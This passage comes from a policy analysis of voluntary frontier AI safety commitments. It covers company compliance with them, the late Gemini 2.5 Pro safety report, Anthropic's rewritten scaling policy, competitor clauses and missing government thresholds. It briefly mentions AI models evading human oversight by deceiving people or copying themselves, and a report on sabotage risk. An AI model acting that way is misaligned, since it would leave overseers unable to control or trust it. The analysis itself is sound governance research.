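| Publish a summary of the framework where necessary | All twelve had published frameworks | Nothing |

The first three duties have wide precedent, and any company that had kept its Seoul promise would already be familiar with them. But the requirement that tiers be measurable is stricter than it looks. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds in its framework and defends them as more flexible while the science is young. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. If the AI Office insists on measurability, even the leading companies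 will have to change their frameworks.

Outside evaluation and incident reporting have the least precedent in industry practice, so they are the clearest cases of the European drafters going beyond it, although the Act already included a duty to report serious incidents. Companies had talked about outside oversight for years, but mostly as something to explore.

When it was published, the code required less than the twelve companies were already doing. The final text also had a looser rule on securing model weights, which brought the code closer to existing practice.

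The code could matter most for companies that did not keep their Seoul promise. Mistral AI signed both texts but still had no published framework in METR's December 2025 count. If it offers a model that carries systemic risk, it now has to write a framework and give it to the AI Office. It may already have done so privately, which a count of public documents would not show.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines neared in the US and the EU. Meta had refused to sign the code, so it cannot have acted because of its signature. It may have been responding to the Act itself or to SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The index also found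 that the fuller frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

### Catching up with the leaders

All three texts did more to spread the leaders' practices than to improve on them. Spreading them could still be valuable, because even the leaders' practices differ widely. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

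Every company, including Anthropic, would therefore have to do much more to comply with a text that required all the best existing practices. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk and who checks them, where the best combination of existing practices scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored nothing for involving internal auditors. These governance practices would not require new science, since auditors and risk officers are common in other industries.

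These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. The standard is also ambitious for a young industry, and Siméon Campos helped both to devise it and to apply it. But the comparison between companies depends little on whether 100% is a realistic target.

The international texts did not gather the best practices in this way. Because each Seoul signatory filled in the details itself, a newcomer could meet the commitments with a much weaker document than Anthropic's. On the day of the announcement, Stein-Perlman worried that people might not notice if a company published a nearly meaningless policy. He wrote that most of the signatories did not employ specialists in evaluating dangerous capabilities.

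Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had identified yet. Drafters who began with company frameworks would have found little to copy on either subject. This is a drawback of letting industry set the agenda, even if no company lobbied against such measures.

The texts might have added something for the leading companies by making existing promises harder to abandon. That has not worked well for the promise to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier versions of that promise.

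The White House pledge of September 2026 calls for something most of the leading companies have not done. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its four points center on independent audits and internal controls. These are among the weakest parts of the existing frameworks, so the new pledge could add more to the leading companies' existing practice than the 2023 pledges did.

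## Whether signatories kept to the texts and who can rewrite them

Outsiders have mostly had to rely on company documents to judge whether signatories kept their promises. By that measure, the leading developers kept most of their White House pledges, while companies that joined later showed much less evidence of doing so. The Seoul commitments are harder to check because they set few deadlines and let a company change its approach if it explains why. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, although a similar promise is the strongest part of the Seoul text.

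### Scoring the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the White House pledges and covers all 16 companies that had made them by the end of 2024. It divides the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own wording. The pledge on model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

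The team accepted as evidence only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, such as model cards, blog posts and research papers, and excluded news reports, leaks and outside evaluations. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and had to give a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the pledges.

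The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, came last with 13%. Inflection AI scored 37% although it was one of the original seven, and the eight companies that joined in September 2023 averaged less than 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the original group's business practices fitted the pledges better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what those companies would have done anyway.

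The September group had also accepted a different scope clause, in which the White House compared a new model with the company's own most advanced model instead of with the whole market. A company could therefore no longer avoid the pledges just by staying behind the leaders.

Companies scored highest on the pledge to mark AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. That figure is inflated because many companies got full marks without making any audio or image models, but the eight that did make them still averaged 84%, more than for any other pledge.

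Security for model weights had the lowest average score, 17%. Eleven companies had published nothing that satisfied any of the three indicators, and only Anthropic described an insider-threat program. These low scores are weak evidence of poor security, since a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. The scores for rewarding outsiders who report flaws are better evidence of what companies do, because a reward that nobody knows about won't attract many reports. The average there was 34%, and half the companies scored zero.

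Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Only they had tested for every risk on the White House's list. No company met the standard for helping citizens understand AI.

The companies may have kept more of their promises than the 53% average suggests, because only one of the eight pledges, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company could keep the others without leaving any public evidence. The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

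Reviewers who graded the safety frameworks were harsher. The Midas Project gave no company more than a B- on the Seoul commitments in early 2025, and Stelling and colleagues gave the best framework only 34%. The results differ largely because Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had done something that a pledge mentioned, while Stelling and colleagues compared frameworks with risk management in other industries. A company could therefore keep most of its White House pledges and still have a poor framework.

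### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests. Within days, according to TIME, it had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model went into full production.

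Journalists quickly noticed the gap, and Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had also promised the White House a report on every major release more powerful than the current state of the art, a promise that almost certainly covered this model.

Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and added a 17-page document with detailed results on 28 April. It had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them or disclose whether they included the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute.

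On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 parliamentarians, including members of both houses at Westminster and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish a timeline for its safety reports, and to say who had tested each new model and when.

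Google denied the accusation. A spokesperson said in a statement that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google also named three outside testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that the UK institute had received the model only after its release.

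Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends on the paragraph:

- Paragraph I requires a risk assessment before deployment, and the company should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had run its own tests before release, so a breach is hard to establish. Even the campaigners, in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, alleged only that Google had violated the spirit of this paragraph.
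- Paragraph VII requires public transparency but sets no deadline. A report that comes 22 days late is much less useful to the people already using the model, but the text does not clearly forbid the delay.
- Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Google left this unanswered for five months, even when reporters asked directly about the UK institute.

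The strongest case against Google concerns paragraph VIII, which it probably did not meet until August. Google could argue that the paragraph calls for a general description of its process, not a list of testers for each model. But readers of its reports in the spring of 2025 could not tell whether any government had tested its most capable model, which is the kind of information the paragraph covers.

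The parliamentarians were also right about the word "experimental". The Seoul text does not define "deployment", so a company can postpone its duties by calling a public release something else.

Other developers besides Google published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report on it by the end of August. Nolan adds that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul text covers only frontier models, but it lets each company decide whether a model qualifies. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

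### Anthropic's new policy

A Seoul signatory that changes its approach has to explain why in public, but it does not need permission from a government or the other signatories.

Anthropic had already used such freedom. In 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days later than its policy required. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The lapse was minor and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, but the company that missed the deadline also had the power to change it.

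The rewrite of February 2026 was much more important. The table compares it with the previous version and with the Seoul text.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company cannot make a model safe enough | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy it | Pause training, withdraw the model or delete its weights | No general duty to pause |
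| Rivals lack safeguards | No exception | A footnote allows weaker safeguards | The strictest measures are recommendations for the whole industry |
| Informing governments | Share details "as appropriate" | Notify the US government when a model needs more than basic safeguards | No such promise |
| Informing the public | Be transparent, with exceptions for risk and trade secrets | Summaries of test reports with each new model | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

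In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company wrote that if a model in training became as capable as one whose required security was not yet ready, "we will pause training until" that security was ready.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. Stricter measures, such as securing model weights against most state-backed hackers, became recommendations, and the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

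In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could dramatically speed up research. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Anthropic has no duty to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the commercial pressure to continue would be greatest.

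Paragraph IV of the Seoul text allows companies to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk is below their thresholds, and it makes no exception for companies whose rivals are careless. Anthropic's new policy allows it to continue even after concluding that the risk is high, if it believes the benefits justify this. If it decided to continue mainly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, would both have to approve.

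On a plain reading, the new policy is therefore incompatible with paragraph IV, but Anthropic has two defenses. The clause on changing approaches refers to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which includes paragraph IV. Companies may also define their thresholds by any relevant risk factor, so Anthropic could base one on how much danger its model adds beyond that of models rivals have already released. Both defenses are plausible, but they would leave little of the promise to stop. Anthropic noted in version 2.2 that its policy helped to satisfy the Seoul commitments, but the new policy does not mention them.

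Anthropic has not yet used the new freedom in the way critics fear. In February it wrote that the situation it was preparing for had not arisen. In April 2026 it added that it might also pause in cases the policy doesn't cover, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. These additions clarify its intentions but create no new duty. The July version was the fifth in less than five months. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust.

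### Anthropic's reasons and the response

Anthropic's main argument is that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. It says that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is sound if rivals would quickly build an equally dangerous model anyway. It is less convincing if a pause by a leading developer would persuade governments or competitors to act, which was one purpose of the original policy.

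In the post that accompanied the change, Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds had not worked as it had hoped. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not prove that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was inconclusive. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had expected a model that crossed a threshold to provide clear evidence for government action, but the evidence was too ambiguous.

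The company added that governments had moved slowly and that some safeguards were beyond any single developer. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It wrote that it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

These reasons also matter for the Seoul text. Governments made thresholds central to the commitments less than a year after Anthropic first published its policy, before anyone had much experience of applying them. Anthropic, which had used thresholds the longest, then found them ambiguous in practice. The Seoul text has no procedure for governments to correct it in light of that experience.

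Williams and Freund, two GovAI researchers writing in a personal capacity, gave the change qualified approval in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A closer look made them more positive, especially about the new risk reports and a published list of safety goals, which they thought would make the company more transparent. They were also less worried than others about the lost promise, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain a promise it would not honor. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force a costly pause.

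The risk reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. At first the policy required an outside review only when a report covered an extremely capable model and had significant redactions. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one. Outsiders can still use what Anthropic publishes, as METR did in its critical October 2026 review. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the additional reporting. They also think a company that believes only collective action can work should campaign harder for regulation.

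Some critics have lost trust in Anthropic. According to Williams and Freund, they complain that the company let people believe its promise was more binding than it was. The old document supports this complaint, because Anthropic put the commitment at the start of the summary and the exception in the 17th footnote, twelve pages into the main text.

The timing also helps the critics, because a threshold gives outsiders little assurance if the company can raise it just as its models approach it. The old policy required Anthropic to argue that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the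 policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had not ignored the issue, since it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy already had an exception for competitors' behavior before the rewrite, and that exception had grown over time. When the company signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, the exception covered only extreme emergencies. That October, Anthropic added a broader footnote. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

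The footnote weakened a commitment five months after Anthropic signed the Seoul text. The policy's change log, which describes the most notable changes in that version, does not mention the footnote.

Other leading developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and conclude that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic took a similar position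 a year later.

These clauses address a real problem, since a safeguard at one company prevents little harm if a criminal can use another company's model instead. But each company judges its rivals, often with little information about their safeguards, and if one relaxes its safeguards, the others can have a reason to follow. OpenAI's promise to stay above the rival's level would slow such a decline, though not prevent it. Anthropic's new policy also commits it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost.

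### What governments did

Neither the British nor the South Korean government appears to have said publicly whether Google kept the Seoul commitments or whether Anthropic's new policy is compatible with them. The letter to Google came from individual parliamentarians, who had no power to demand an answer. Peter Kyle, who became Britain's technology secretary in July 2024, had said while campaigning that year that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. But by February 2025, according to TIME, the British government had delayed its plans to regulate AI as it tried to align more closely with the Trump administration.

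President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the 2023 pledges in place, still without any mechanism to monitor them. Wang and colleagues suggest that for future pledges, each company report after six months on what it has done about each pledge and what it would not have done without the pledge.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard account of accountability with three conditions: others can observe what a company does, a competent body can make the company justify its conduct, and that body can impose consequences. In the Gemini case, Google eventually disclosed most of the information. Journalists and parliamentarians asked for a justification but could not compel one, and no official body imposed consequences.

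A company that signed the EU code has less freedom to revise its duties, because the AI Office can question its framework and the Act applies whatever the framework contains. Anthropic now addresses its legal duties in separate documents, including one it calls a Frontier Compliance Framework. This allowed it to drop the promise to pause from its voluntary policy in February 2026, though it had no power to change its obligations under the Act.

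## What the texts leave out

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause partly because the Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds. Governments had planned to develop shared thresholds but never did. Several other proposals from the same period, including licenses for developers and compulsory audits, are missing from the texts or appear only in part. Company influence may explain some of these gaps, but there are often simpler explanations.

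### How a first draft narrows the debate

When drafters start from a company's practice, people tend to argue about its details. Once drafting started from thresholds set by companies, people could still debate how specific a threshold should be and how much of it a company should publish, but anyone who wanted a regulator to set the thresholds needed a different document. Similarly, someone commenting on the third draft of the EU code could suggest a better deadline for incident reports but could hardly propose a whole new system.

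Some of the US policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 described this problem. One, from a European think tank, thought the period before a draft exists was "potentially the most important", because the shape of the law is decided then. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than officials do, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A British expert pointed out that a technical debate can exclude groups with a stake in what is really a political question.

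Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, and influence through academia in 10. This is fairly good evidence that people who followed US policy closely thought companies were shaping the options. It is also somewhat relevant to the international texts, because the examples included the White House pledges.

The interview study by Wei and colleagues cannot show how much influence companies had on any international text. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the Seoul summit and the drafting of the EU code. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, contacted nobody working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, and looked only for harmful influence. They also showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence, which may have prompted some people to mention agenda-setting. Most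 interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy, and Wei and colleagues warn that capture in international institutions may take very different forms.

Nor does a starting text settle everything, as the G7's additions to the White House pledges showed.

### Seven options that are missing or incomplete

Researchers, campaigners and a few executives proposed measures that went further than the four texts. Members of the public could also do so in 2024, when the OECD held an open consultation on thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the 45 participants' answers.

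- Licensing: Sam Altman asked for it in 2023 and *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed it, but none of the texts contains anything similar.
- Liability: Thirteen participants in the OECD consultation wanted accountability and liability requirements for systems that exceed a threshold. The Seoul signatories promised to assign responsibility within the company, but none of the texts settles who pays if a model causes harm.
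- Thresholds set by governments: Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, described regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, asked governments to adopt interim thresholds at the Paris summit. The EU AI Act's computing threshold only determines which models carry extra duties, and companies that sign the EU code still define their own risk tiers.
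- Compulsory independent audits: ARC Evals had asked for outside checks, and five consultation participants wanted compulsory outside evaluation through licensing or certification. The EU code comes closest, since it requires outside evaluation of some models. But an evaluator tests a model, while an auditor would also check whether the company follows its own policies.
- Limits on development: In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The nearest equivalent is the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its own thresholds.
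- Rules on internal use: A company can use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it, if it releases it at all. The UK guide's advice to tell the authorities about a model before training it did not survive in Seoul, and the White House pledge on model weights does not limit what the company itself does with them.
- Labor and market concentration: An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the industry's preferred measures of safety and fairness distracted from AI's effects on jobs and inequality. The White House signatories promised to support training for workers. None of the texts deals with market concentration.

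Governments discussed jobs and market concentration elsewhere. At the Paris summit, 58 countries signed a declaration that urged against "market concentration", according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* adds that the signatories wanted to share more knowledge about AI's impact on the job market. These statements described the governments' own aims and included no promises from companies.

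### What became of the governments' thresholds

Shared thresholds were the option governments came closest to adopting. On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies made their commitments, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which an AI model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit in February 2025.

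Countries stated only an ambition to develop proposals, which is much weaker than a promise to adopt thresholds. The UK government nevertheless announced that they had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would together set the level at which risks became severe.

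The ministers identified two kinds of dangerous capability. A model might help someone who is not acting for a state to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. But they did not say how much help with a weapon would be too much, and a threshold has to specify that.

The OECD then collected opinions through the public consultation and by taking part in a survey of 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society in September and October 2024. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

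| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts rejected the last statement more firmly than any other in the survey. Their view conflicts with the Seoul commitments, which give each company the final say. They did not want governments to decide alone either, and preferred to involve several groups.

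People from the private sector, about a fifth of those who gave their sector, were less keen on outside oversight. When asked whether a company should notify an independent public body if a model exceeds a capability threshold, they gave an average rating of 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. Schuett and colleagues caution that the questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Most invitees came from the OECD's own network of experts, so the results do not represent the whole field.

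The work continued on 7 February 2025, three days before the main Paris summit, with a two-hour session on a university campus outside the city. According to *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (OECD, 2025), the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute organized the session as an official side event. The speakers included staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU AI Office, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, and specialists in nuclear power and aviation.

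The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarizes the discussion. In aviation, the US regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. Participants thought it would be hard to set a similar number for frontier AI, because the systems keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The session produced no proposed threshold and left open, among other questions, what should happen if a model crossed one.

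At the main summit, governments did not take the matter further. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accuses the organizers of ignoring the Seoul promises "entirely". This is a little harsh given the side event, but other accounts agree that safety had lost its place on the agenda. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says the French hosts deliberately shifted the focus from safety to AI adoption. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that the program also included no follow-up from the companies that had promised safety frameworks.

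The omission came despite public interest. According to Renaissance Numérique (2025), a consultation for the summit that reached more than 11,000 citizens and 200 expert organizations had identified risk thresholds as a key concern. A working group of 29 states, seven technology companies and ten civil society organizations also met for seven months before the summit. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, describes its task as finding points of consensus and mapping what AI governance needed, which falls well short of setting limits.

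In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. A red line prohibits a use or behavior altogether, while most thresholds only require better safeguards. The campaign gave examples, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. Its supporters wanted to build on companies' voluntary commitments and enforce them. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, as well as Zhipu, which signed as an organization under its newer name, Z.ai. So at least some people in the industry wanted firmer rules than their companies had promised in Seoul.

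The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced new company pledges but no thresholds. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, global developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam made two voluntary promises, according to Fortune (2026) and ThePrint. They would share anonymized, aggregated data on how people use AI, to help officials make policy, and improve the testing of models in many languages, as Asianet Newsable reports. Both are useful. Multilingual testing, for instance, could reveal that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but not in Hindi. But neither pledge would stop a company from developing or releasing anything. Brookings (2026) saw the summit as part of a wider shift from safety towards the spread of AI and economic development.

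Governments became more interested in limits later in 2026. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The same month the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). *Statement on RSI 2026*, from the nonprofits CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect (2026), goes further and urges limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Such limits would have to cover companies' internal use of models.

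On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The red lines campaign's deadline is less than a month away, and governments have not announced an agreement. Guterres's timetable suggests that he did not expect one by then.

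### Does an omission show influence?

Companies had an interest in keeping most of these options out of the texts, but that does not prove they did. The kind of document explains some omissions. A license works only if an authority can refuse it, and that takes a law. The EU code could not create a licensing system either, because it interprets an act that has none.

Company opposition is also a doubtful explanation for the absence of licensing, since Altman had publicly asked for it. He may not have spoken for the industry, though, and Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. If so, the industry may have done little to push for licenses, whether or not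 it strongly opposed them.

The texts' voluntary form is a weaker excuse for the other gaps. A voluntary text cannot change liability law, but companies could have promised to carry insurance or compensate victims. They could also have promised to accept thresholds set by governments, or to let an auditor check their records every year.

Governments may not have wanted licenses, liability rules or compulsory audits. The Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers issued in their own name and no company signed, contains none of these either. The ministers recognized a role for themselves in "promoting credible external evaluations" and in managing the risks of models that were "commercially or publicly available", which leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Companies could have influenced the ministers too, but officials who wanted much stricter rules would probably have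 put more of them in their own text.

The same explanation fits what happened to the thresholds. Both the UK and the US changed governments between the Seoul and Paris summits, and neither signed the Paris declaration. In Paris, Vice President Vance said that the US "cannot and will not" accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, according to ORF America's *Paris AI Action Summit*. That position suited the companies, but no published document shows that they asked governments to abandon the thresholds. There were also real technical difficulties. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) concludes that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only after a crisis.

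The case that companies influenced what the texts leave out is strongest for independent audits and outside evaluation. A voluntary text can include both, and Google opposed compulsory outside assessment during the EU drafting. But the EU experts still required some outside evaluation, so the Act allowed more of it than the companies claimed.

Government papers from before the first drafts would best distinguish between these explanations. If officials had compulsory audits on an early list of options and removed them after meeting a company, that would be good evidence of influence, especially if the company's papers showed it had asked for the change. If audits were never on the list, investigators would need to know where the list came from. It would be an example of agenda-setting if officials had copied the list from company policies, but not if they had considered audits and rejected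 them as too expensive or premature.

The most useful evidence on the thresholds would be any proposals officials drafted between May 2024 and February 2025, along with the companies' comments on them. If there were no drafts, governments most likely lost interest or did not know how to proceed. If a draft contained specific limits and officials dropped it after companies objected, the companies would bear much more of the responsibility. The most obvious place to look is the UK's technology department, which helped organize both the Seoul summit and the session outside Paris.

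## How voluntary wording becomes law and technical standard

A voluntary text has more effect once a law, a court or a standards body refers to it. The EU and California have passed laws that build on voluntary practice, and developers can now face fines over safety documents of a kind that companies first published voluntarily. At the US federal level, voluntary pledges have so far led mainly to further pledges.

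### Relying on the EU code

The AI Act describes the duties of model providers in general terms. Under Article 53, every provider must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, a provider whose model carries systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Both articles allow a provider to rely on the code to show that it complies.

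This permission lasts only until a harmonized standard exists, meaning a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which signatories of the code do not. The code is therefore legally a stopgap, but the people who write the standard will probably start from it. Concessions that companies won in 2025 could then carry over into a text with greater legal force.

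A provider that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a provider could compare its measures with those in the code and explain the differences. It also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information. Meta, which refused to sign, therefore still has good reason to measure itself against the code.

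The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents, evaluate models and, if necessary, restrict them or have them withdrawn from the market. Article 101 tells the Commission to take commitments made under a code into account when it sets a fine, so signatories may receive smaller fines. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly those on high-risk systems, but left the August 2026 date for these fines unchanged. In November 2026 it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, which shows that it has begun to supervise them, though questioning is the mildest of its powers.

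### State laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest case of a voluntary practice becoming law. Legislators wrote in its findings that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The law requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

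| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes a framework | Every signatory | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company |
| Risks that safeguards cannot control | Do not develop or deploy the model | No duty to stop |
| Changes to the framework | Explain them publicly | Publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
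| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Models used only inside the company | Not mentioned separately | Cover them in the framework and send the state regular summaries of the risk |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires developers to tell the state more than the Seoul text does, and it restores some of the reporting to authorities that the UK guide described. But it omits the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below set thresholds.

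A company could still write that promise into its framework, and California's attorney general could then sue if the company broke it. The risk of a lawsuit gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave the promise out. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so a promise in its voluntary policy does not automatically become enforceable.

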